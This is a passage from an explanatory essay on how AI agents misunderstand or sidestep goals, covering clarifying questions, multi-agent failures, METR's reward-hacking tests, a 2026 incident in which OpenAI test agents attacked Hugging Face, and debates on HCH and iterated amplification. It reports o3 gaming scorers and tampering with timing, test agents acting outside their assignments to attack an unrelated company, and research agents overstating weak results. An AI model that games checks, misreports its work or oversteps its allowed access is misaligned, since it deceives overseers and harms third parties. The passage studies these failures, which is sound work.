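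Vijayvargiya and colleagues point out that their summaries left out more than most vague reports do, and that real users may be less patient than a simulated one. Some models may also have seen the faults and their repairs in training, which would make missing information matter less. More importantly for the donor list, the summaries left out facts about a fault that everyone knew was to be repaired, so an agent that notices a missing error message may still fail to ask what a list is for.

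The difference between the two Sonnet models suggests that agents are improving, but researchers still treat asking questions as a skill that models need to learn. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measured which kinds of missing information most affect the success of software tasks and which questions users can answer, then used the results to train models to ask better questions.

### Handing work from one agent to another

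Some AI products divide a job among several agents. In ChatDev, which writes small programs, agents play the staff of a software company, including a chief executive, and pass instructions and drafts to one another in ordinary language.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 runs of seven such systems. The systems failed at between 41 and 87 per cent of their tasks. Six experts read 150 of the records and sorted the failures into 14 types, and a language model then labelled all the runs. The shares below are of all the failures it found, rather than of runs, because one run could contain several.

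| What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Repeated steps already completed | 15.7% |
| Acted differently from its own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| Did not recognise that the task was finished | 12.4% |
| Departed from the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| Checked the result incorrectly | 9.1% |
| Checked too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| Drifted away from the task | 7.4% |
| Made a wrong assumption instead of asking | 6.8% |
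| Six other types | about 15% |

Three of these types could involve a misunderstood goal: departing from the requirements, drifting away from the task, and assuming instead of asking. Together they make up 26 per cent. That figure probably overestimates misunderstanding, because an agent can depart from a requirement that it understands but cannot meet. For example, the researchers asked ChatDev for a word game that chose a new word each day without a fixed list, but the program it produced used one. The instruction was already clear, so a better explanation would probably not have helped.

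Withheld information made up less than 1 per cent of failures. In one case, an agent knew what form a username had to take but did not tell its supervisor. The supervisor did not ask, and its attempts to log in kept failing. Cemri and colleagues think that preventing such failures requires agents that are better at inferring what others know, and that a standard message format would not be enough.

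Poor checking was much more common. ChatDev wrote a chess program and passed it because the code ran, without checking its moves against the rules of chess. Adding a check against the overall aim of the task raised ChatDev's success rate by 15.6 per cent. Clarifying the agents' roles, so that the chief executive agent had the final say, raised it by 9.4 per cent. The underlying model was the same throughout, so part of the problem was how people had organised the agents.

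The underlying models were mostly GPT-4o and others of its generation. The percentages are also less certain than they look. The labelling model agreed well with the human experts on the records both had examined, but it missed about a quarter of the failures the experts had marked. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that several models judging the same failed runs sometimes gave different causes. The finding that no single fault dominates is therefore more reliable than the exact ranking.

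The pattern also depends on the agents sharing one system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looked at agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Three of Cemri's failure types, including repeated steps, do not arise there. They made up about a fifth of the failures in the earlier study. Other types become more severe, and new ones appear. An agent can also serve its own employer by doing something that counts as a failure for another agent's employer. This is closer to the conflicts of interest in Oakland than to a misunderstanding.

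### When the system grasps the goal and does something else

*Specification gaming* means meeting the stated measure of success in a way that defeats its purpose. Programmers often measure an AI system's success with a *scorer*, a program that runs the system's work and marks it. A flaw in the scorer can let the system earn marks without doing the work.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives several examples from tests of coding ability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, calls the same behaviour "reward hacking". In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast version of a calculation. The scorer worked out the correct answer, ran o3's program, compared the two results and measured the time. O3's program returned the answer that the scorer had already stored, and interfered with the timing so that it appeared to finish almost at once. It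 met the measure perfectly without doing the calculation.

In older examples of gaming, the system did not understand what its designers intended. METR mentions a program that learned to play a boat-racing game without any general knowledge of what the objects in it represented. Such a program could not tell a loophole from a clever solution, but o3 apparently could. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the calculation matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

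An answer given afterwards is weaker evidence than it seems, because o3 may have formed that judgement only when somebody asked. But METR has two other pieces of evidence. At its request, OpenAI searched the private reasoning o3 had written during earlier tests, and in the passages METR reviewed, o3 discussed the cheating in much the same terms as in its open output. METR also told o3, in four different ways, not to cheat.

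One such instruction would have corrected an assistant at the charity who had merely misunderstood. But telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and it still planned to game the scorer in most of its 20 attempts with each instruction. When the prompt said that the results would help scientists with real research, o3 planned to game the scorer in 14 of 20 attempts.

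Some cases were less clear. On some tasks, o3 reliably answered that its actions matched the user's intention, so those may have been honest misreadings, to the extent that the term applies to a model. In another task, models used operations that the instructions had forbidden, and METR could not tell whether they were gaming the scorer or had lost track of the rule. Misreading an instruction and sidestepping it are distinct in principle, but it can take a lot of work to tell which has occurred.

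Gaming was rare in most of METR's tests, appearing in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on a broad set of tasks. On a second set it was more than 43 times as common, or roughly 30 per cent. The models could read the whole scoring program in the second set, which may have made its flaws easier to notice, but those tasks were also harder. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a small test with four scenarios, found that the behaviour depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. METR's finding that instructions barely help may therefore apply only to the task it used.

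METR attributes this gaming to how developers train the models. They partly reward high scores, which strengthens whatever raises the score, including cheating. This makes gaming somewhat like shirking in principal-agent theory, although a shirking employee saves himself effort, and it isn't clear that a model gains anything. In METR's tests, o3 was not rewarded for its scores, so it was presumably carrying over a habit it had learned from training in similar settings.

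### What drove the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In a much more serious case, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone on its own target, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and had nothing to do with their assignments.

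Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied why in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three researchers, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days and had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that this was the most common motive in the agents' written reasoning, and that they wanted the information in order to trick the scorer or tamper with it. Other agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks or for access to shared computers.

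The people who set the test wrongly believed that every target had a weakness the agents could use. Some had none, and the agents that began the cheating usually had one of these impossible tasks. The agents also misunderstood the test. They had soon found a way to produce the required answers without doing the tasks, but they thought the scorer would reject answers obtained that way. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

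Agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assignments, so neither mistake makes it a case of a misread goal. Explaining their assignments to them would have repeated what they had already written down. Instructing them to report an impossible task and stop might have prevented the situation that led to the attack, but the investigation did not test this.

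The findings have some limits. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material because there was so much of it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. A model's written reasoning may also leave out some of what influences its behaviour. Most of the activity came from a single internal model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and only about 5 per cent came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident therefore shows that gaming still occurred a year after METR's tests, but not how often current models would do the same.

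### Comparing the remedies

Clarifying questions have the strongest direct evidence of any remedy for a misread goal, since every model in the Ambig-SWE experiment did better when it had to ask. They are also the only remedy that can reveal something the user forgot to say. But the benefit came when models were required to ask, and an agent that asks about everything will annoy its users until they ignore it. A sensible rule is to have the agent look for the answer itself first and then ask about the consequences for the user, as the more successful models did.

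A user whose conversation has gone wrong, and who already knows what is missing, should probably collect what they have said into one message and start a new conversation with it. Laban and colleagues tried two ways of repeating the earlier messages within a conversation. GPT-4o scored 59 per cent with the pieces alone, 65 per cent when each new message repeated all the previous ones, and 77 per cent when a final message restated everything. It scored 91 per cent when it received the bulleted list at the start of a new conversation.

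Many programmers write that message in advance, as a file of standing instructions for a coding agent. Yang and colleagues took a file for building websites, shared by users of the coding program Cursor, and compared it with three revised versions. Length is in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

| Version of the instructions | Length | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| As shared | 431 | 44% |
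| Expanded by OpenAI's tool for improving prompts | 1,158 | 50% |
| Rewritten after checking results against each requirement | 654 | 54% |
| Cut to the requirements that made a difference | 121 | 47% |

The shortest version of the instructions did slightly better than the original at little more than a quarter of the length, and the longest was not the best. The best version came from checking which requirements the agent had missed and rewriting the instructions to address them. This result comes from one task, and even with the best version the agent left nearly half the requirements unmet. But it fits the evidence from software teams that people learn what to write by seeing what others make from it.

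A third approach is to give reasons as well as rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec are public documents that set out how each company wants its models to behave and explain much of the reasoning. As with a commander's intent, the hope is that the reasons will guide the model where no rule applies.

METR's results suggest that this is not enough on its own. The models it tested could say which behaviour their developers didn't want and why, and claimed they would never do it, but they still gamed the scorer. The company whose agents attacked Hugging Face had published its Model Spec well before the attack. Neither case shows how much such a document helps, because neither includes an otherwise identical model trained without it, which might have behaved worse. Shattuck's study of intent statements also lacked such a comparison. With AI systems, researchers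 could make one by training one copy of a model on the rules alone and another on the rules with their reasons, then testing both in situations the rules don't cover.

The more promising remedies for gaming change the training or the scorer. METR thinks training models to respect intentions in a wider range of settings might be enough, because its tests were more like the settings where models learn to get high scores than those where they learn to follow instructions. It warns against simply punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, because the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. It would rather use the monitor to find flaws in the scorer and fix them. A manager who finds staff gaming a target faces a similar choice between disciplining them and choosing a better target.

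### How an AI system differs from a human subordinate

A language model is trained on far more text than any assistant has read. The director could use one to find out how charities usually address a couple, or what the legal rules are for people who have opted out of letters. This general knowledge is probably why Yang's models could meet so many unstated formatting requirements.

The model has much less information about the charity itself. No published text mentions that a volunteer prints the letters straight from the spreadsheet. The human assistant could learn this by walking past the volunteer's desk, and might already know it without having thought of it as information. The model has such details only if somebody puts them in the prompt or in files it can search. The director therefore has to supply details that no employee would need to be told, and these are the ones she is least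 likely to notice she has left out.

The assistant will also remember the widow's telephone call next year, whereas a model starts each new task with no memory of the organisation unless someone has kept a record and provides it. That record must either go in the prompt, where Yang's longer lists did worse, or be searched, and the open models in *MIRAGE* got worse at searching as the conversation grew. If the charity's supplier replaces the model, behaviour that staff rely on may also change overnight.

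The director can test a model far more cheaply than a person. Laban and colleagues estimate that their 200,000 conversations cost about $5,000, or two and a half cents each. She could send the same request in ten separate conversations and compare the lists. If the model leaves out the dead donors one time in five, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of the ten lists will omit them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The difference between the lists would show her that she had unknowingly left the model to decide whether to include them.

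She would learn nothing from ten lists that all contain the dead donors, and AI coding agents have repeated one another's mistakes much as Knight and Leveson's students did. But she can change the request and try again. If she adds that the list is for thank-you letters and the dead donors disappear, she has learned that this sentence made the difference. She could never run that test on her assistant, because he could not forget about the letters once he knew.

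## Whether AI systems organised like a bureaucracy would fail the same way

The charity's director could run ten copies of a model at once. Some AI researchers have proposed using enormous numbers of limited workers who divide up a hard question and check one another's answers. Wentworth made his remark about the boss and the underlings while arguing that such a system would fail the way bureaucracies do.

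### How HCH and iterated amplification work

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2018) imagines a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to help him. In effect, Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano calls this recursive process HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

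A reader pointed out under the post that if every copy simply passed its question on, the chain would never end and no work would get done. Hugh has to answer the questions he can and break up the others. The reader's example was a mathematical conjecture. Hugh can't prove it, but he sees that he could if he had three smaller results, so he asks for those. A copy asked for one of them may need three smaller results of its own. The copies then pass their proofs back up until Hugh can put them together.

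Another reader asked what such a system could solve if it had ten levels and each person had one day and could ask ten questions. That makes 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ people, or about 1.1 billion, who would do some three million years of work in total. Christiano guessed that they could get from knowing no calculus to roughly general relativity. He assumed that they could also send one another *pointers*, references that let the recipient look up or question something that isn't written out in full. He said that most people were less optimistic, and the reader replied that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus.

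The idea is appealing because a person can often judge a small step in an argument that is too long to judge as a whole. If a trustworthy person takes every step, the system might reach answers that no one person could, while staying faithful to what the trustworthy person would want. Christiano hoped for this but did not claim to know it. He expected a more guarded Hugh to make the system less capable but more likely to reflect Hugh's interests.

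Nobody can build HCH itself, so Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to train an AI system to approximate it, called *iterated amplification*:

1. A person receives a question and writes several smaller questions that would help to answer it.
2. The AI system answers the smaller questions. At first its answers are random, so the person is really working alone.
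3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The system learns to give that combined answer directly.
5. The person, who now has a slightly better assistant, can answer slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

If the person asks *k* questions each time, *n* rounds of training produce a system that imitates a tree with roughly *k*ⁿ people at the bottom. With two questions and 100 rounds, that would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, people.

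*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes the aim as building powerful assistants that only try to help the people who operate them. Christiano and colleagues wanted to avoid training a system on a proxy. A system rewarded for users' reported satisfaction, for example, may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. In iterated amplification, the system learns the goal from how the person chooses questions and combines answers, and no one writes down a measure of success for the whole task.

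This removes one specification but adds many others, because every smaller question is also a specification. The worker who receives it may see very little of the whole. If the task involves a hundred-page design document, each worker might read only a few facts from it. The ten-level tree contains more than a billion handovers, and most of its workers would know far less about the purpose than Wentworth's underlings did.

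Christiano and colleagues tested their method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The system learned from tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a problem, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of examples with correct answers. The researchers used a program they had written, instead of a person, to divide the problems, so they acknowledged that the tests do not show whether people can divide up interesting real-world problems.

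Ought, which ran the programmers' relay, also had people judge short arguments about film reviews one step at a time, without seeing the review or the other steps. The judges identified some of the bad arguments, but they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, even though no argument had more than five steps.

### Passing the question down whole

Joe Collman, who replied to Wentworth under "The Plan", thought the comparison with bureaucracies was weak. He argued that copies of one person would share all their unselfish aims, and that HCH doesn't need to be efficient, so it could spend more than 99 per cent of its effort on avoiding mistakes. He pictured something closer to science, with many teams trying different approaches, criticising one another and failing more often than they succeed.

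Wentworth answered that more labour can't fix every shortcoming. A person who can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fraud probably can't tell who could, so if she asks more advisers, she still has to judge which of them to trust. He also argued that if the person at the top fails to tell the level below what she wants, nothing further down will correct the error, because only she knows what she wanted.

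Collman proposed several remedies. The person at the top would send the question unaltered to many teams, because if she divided it herself, everything would depend on how she divided it. Other teams would summarise and criticise those teams' work. Workers could follow pointers back to see where a task came from and ask at every step whether they had misunderstood it. Wentworth was replying to the first of these proposals when he made his remark about the boss and the underlings.

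Using many teams helps only with mistakes that differ from team to team. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 5 per cent chance that the wording misleads every team in the same way, and that otherwise each team has an independent 20 per cent chance of misreading it. A single team then goes wrong 24 per cent of the time. If the majority's reading wins, three teams go wrong 15 per cent of the time and eleven teams 6 per cent. Adding more teams can never bring the rate below 5 per cent. Knight and Leveson's students failed together far more often than they would have by chance, and copies of one person have much more in common than those students did.

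But having so much in common also helps them understand one another, which Wentworth's reply leaves out. Suppose the charity's director could hand the donor list to a copy of herself. The copy would have most of what her assistant lacked. It would know that a volunteer prints the letters, and it would be horrified to write to a widow's late husband. She would still have to tell it anything she had decided that morning, because it receives only the question.

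Her copies would share her mistaken beliefs. If she wrongly believed that a printing firm removed dead donors from the list, all of them would believe it too, and cross-checking among them would not raise a doubt. In the terms used for the Warsaw landing, copying a person makes it easier to pass on S but repeats every error in K.

Collman answered that a hand-picked team with good tools and plenty of data could take the place of the single person at the top. Such a team would share fewer blind spots, but its members could mean different things by the same word, as the army officers did with "delay". The designer of such a system faces a trade-off, because people with less knowledge in common are better at catching one another's false beliefs but worse at understanding one another's instructions.

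Asking about misunderstandings at every step also has limits. If one worker in a thousand in the ten-level tree had a question about what the person at the top meant, the person at the top would receive about 1.1 million questions in her one day. Her copies on the levels between could answer many of them, but workers who were wrongly sure they understood would not ask.

### What watching the system can reveal

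Collman thought his hand-picked team could work out the necessary precautions within a couple of weeks if it could consult HCH. Wentworth called this roughly the crux of their disagreement. He argued that people watching a system can't notice that it has overlooked something if they don't know what that thing is, so a team that could not list the precautions beforehand should not expect to find them by using HCH.

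This is too strong as a general claim, because people often recognise an omission they would never have listed. A director who reads ten sample letters can spot one addressed to a dead man without planning to look for it. Disagreement between teams is another signal that doesn't depend on knowing the right answer.

Extra copies can also add to the list of things to look for. Suppose the director asks copies of herself what could go wrong, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of thinking of dead donors. If she asks 100 copies, the chance that at least one mentions them is 99.4 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). She then has to pick the important warnings out of a long list, which is easy in this case because she understands the problem as soon as she reads it. Extra copies don't help with a problem that nobody with her background would ever think of.

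Wentworth's argument is much stronger when nothing in the answer looks wrong and its consequences take a long time to appear. Christiano and his co-authors designed their method for tasks like this, such as setting economic policy, where it may take years to learn whether a decision was good.

He also conceded that his argument applies to people's own thinking, since they cannot see their own omissions either. The sensible test for HCH is therefore whether it overlooks more than its members would if they thought about the problem for a long time in the ordinary way. Wentworth thought it would, because each departure from ordinary thinking needs its own justification, and watching the system cannot provide one. Collman saw no strong reason to expect a cautious HCH to give a confident wrong answer rather than report that it could not answer. Neither had evidence from a working system.

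Collman conceded that Wentworth's case was more reasonable for iterated amplification, because a system that someone has to train lacks the resources to devote whole scientific communities to each question. This concession matters more in practice than the dispute over HCH, which exists only as a thought experiment.

### Whether shared aims and free labour would be enough

In 2022 Wentworth returned to the subject in a post, which he described as an uncharitable rant, mocking the idea of relying on an infinite bureaucracy. Wei Dai, a programmer who has long written about AI alignment, objected that Wentworth was applying intuitions about human institutions to a system that lacks two of their important features. Real people have different interests, and they are expensive. Coordination might stop being scarce if anyone could add more coordinators for almost nothing.

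Dai drew on economic theories of why firms exist and why markets work badly. He argued that these theories all depend on people having different interests, and that if everyone had the same interests, most of the inefficiencies the theories explain would disappear. It would even be unclear why large hierarchical firms exist, since everyone could sell their work on the open market.

Williamson is at least a partial exception, since the loss of control he described did not depend entirely on differing interests. It is also risky to infer much from what the other theories leave out, because an economist who assumes that everybody understands the job will blame incentives for all the trouble, whatever happens in real firms.

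Wentworth had studied some of the same theories and thought the difficulty lay in working out who had contributed what. Prices help with this by carrying information, and he thought they would be useful even to people who shared a single goal. Another participant in the discussion gave the example of a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted one another to be honest, yet they spent hours each week negotiating over who could do what. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, and most of the negotiation stopped.

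Dai accepted that prices do this, but said that conflicting interests make the problem worse because they give people a reason to distort prices. He added that detailed, laborious work need not be a problem for a system with unlimited free labour. His main question was how Wentworth could use experience of real institutions, where people do claim undeserved credit, to predict what would happen without that motive.

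Wentworth replied that he had worked at several startups of about 20 people where everyone seemed to share basically the same aims and hardly anyone tried to manipulate who got credit. They still had plenty of coordination problems.

Wentworth's answer is relevant because people at a startup come about as close to sharing aims as people in ordinary working life do. It is evidence that coordination problems don't disappear once people want the same thing. But Wentworth was reporting from memory, did not count the problems or say how many involved a misunderstood goal, and had no comparison with similar companies whose staff were at odds. Unlike copies of one person, people at a startup also differ in what they know. They have to be paid too, so the example doesn't address Dai's point about free labour.

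Free labour may also add a problem that a company of 20 doesn't have. Wentworth imagined a worker far down the tree who ignores its task and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and gives a persuasive argument for it. If one worker in a million did this in the ten-level tree, there would be about 1,100 such messages. Workers at each level would pass upward the messages they found most convincing, whether or not they were true. This could happen even if every worker meant well. Copies would be especially vulnerable, because if an argument misleads one, it is likely to mislead the rest. A reader had raised a similar worry under Christiano's post, about an answer that persuades whoever reads it to repeat it. Christiano agreed that someone would have to rule out bad solutions of that kind.

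Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out an advantage of identical workers, and Wentworth accepted it. In a human organisation, the effort of teaching everyone an elaborate procedure grows with the number of staff. With one AI model in every position, developers need to work the procedure out only once. Wentworth thought that if the case for HCH rested on this, researchers should prioritise testing it on people. Dai remained sceptical of HCH and said only that Wentworth was too confident about why it would fail.

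### Handing whole research questions to AI agents

By 2026 AI agents could work on a task for days, so researchers could give them an entire problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. The agents therefore could not look up the findings. The people who later graded their work had spent months on the same questions.

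Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for experiments, and full access to a computer and the web. They did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken. They dismissed these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Within ten hours, or 7 per cent of the time available, both agents had given up their most ambitious aims, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that.

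The agents probably did not misunderstand the goal. They had instructions to send their drafts to AI reviewers, who raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. Over dozens of rounds, an agent's review of its own paper never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

Some of the failures resemble those in earlier organisations. As with ChatDev's word game, the instructions were clear, but the agents ignored rules about how long to spend exploring, how often to get reviews and how long the paper could be, so neither paper met the technical requirements for submission.

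These agents were not HCH, and nobody had trained them by iterated amplification to divide questions well, but the results bear on two hopes from the exchanges with Wentworth. The agents partly had Dai's free labour, since both finished with more than half of their money for running the model unspent, although they could see the balance and were encouraged to use it. They also had reviewers in the role of Collman's critics, who found real faults. Wentworth had worried about omissions that nobody notices, but the agents failed to repair many faults that the reviewers had noticed.

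Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the work, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems but consider the papers unambiguously poor. They also repeated the experiment on one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. A fault in the original set-up is therefore a less likely explanation.

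### Whether a checkable goal makes the difference

Agents have done much better at research tasks where a program can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues list several such experiments in which, according to the organisers, agents beat human experts. In one, agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model. Another, by Wen and colleagues, is closer to iterated amplification. Agents working in parallel looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and a program measured how well the strong model performed.

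With an automatic score, an agent can try something, see whether the number improves, and try again. It can also use the score to decide when to stop, which the agents working on the NeurIPS questions judged badly. Those agents had no score to help them decide which hypotheses deserved a serious test or when to abandon an approach. Kirgis and colleagues give much the same explanation for the contrast.

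But the two kinds of task differed in more than checkability. The agents with scored tasks could easily make many attempts, and some competed against people who had limited time, whereas the NeurIPS agents had to match the standard of papers that took months. Organisers may also be keener to publish successes. A fairer comparison would be to give agents the same research question twice, once with a score that the original authors had devised and once without, and have the authors grade both papers.

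A few AI systems have succeeded at open-ended research by a different standard, peer review. One of three manuscripts by AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop in 2025, and a paper by another system, Zochi, reached the main proceedings of a language conference. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that such acceptances mean much. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that get in. If each weak paper has a one in ten chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

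Someone also has to define the score. Before agents could search for faster training methods, a person had to choose speed as the goal, decide how to measure it and set limits on what the agents could change. That person had already turned the requirement into a specification, the step where Wentworth expects things to go wrong. Good results on scored tasks are therefore evidence that agents can pursue a well-specified goal, but not that they would have known what the person wanted if they had been left to write the specification themselves.
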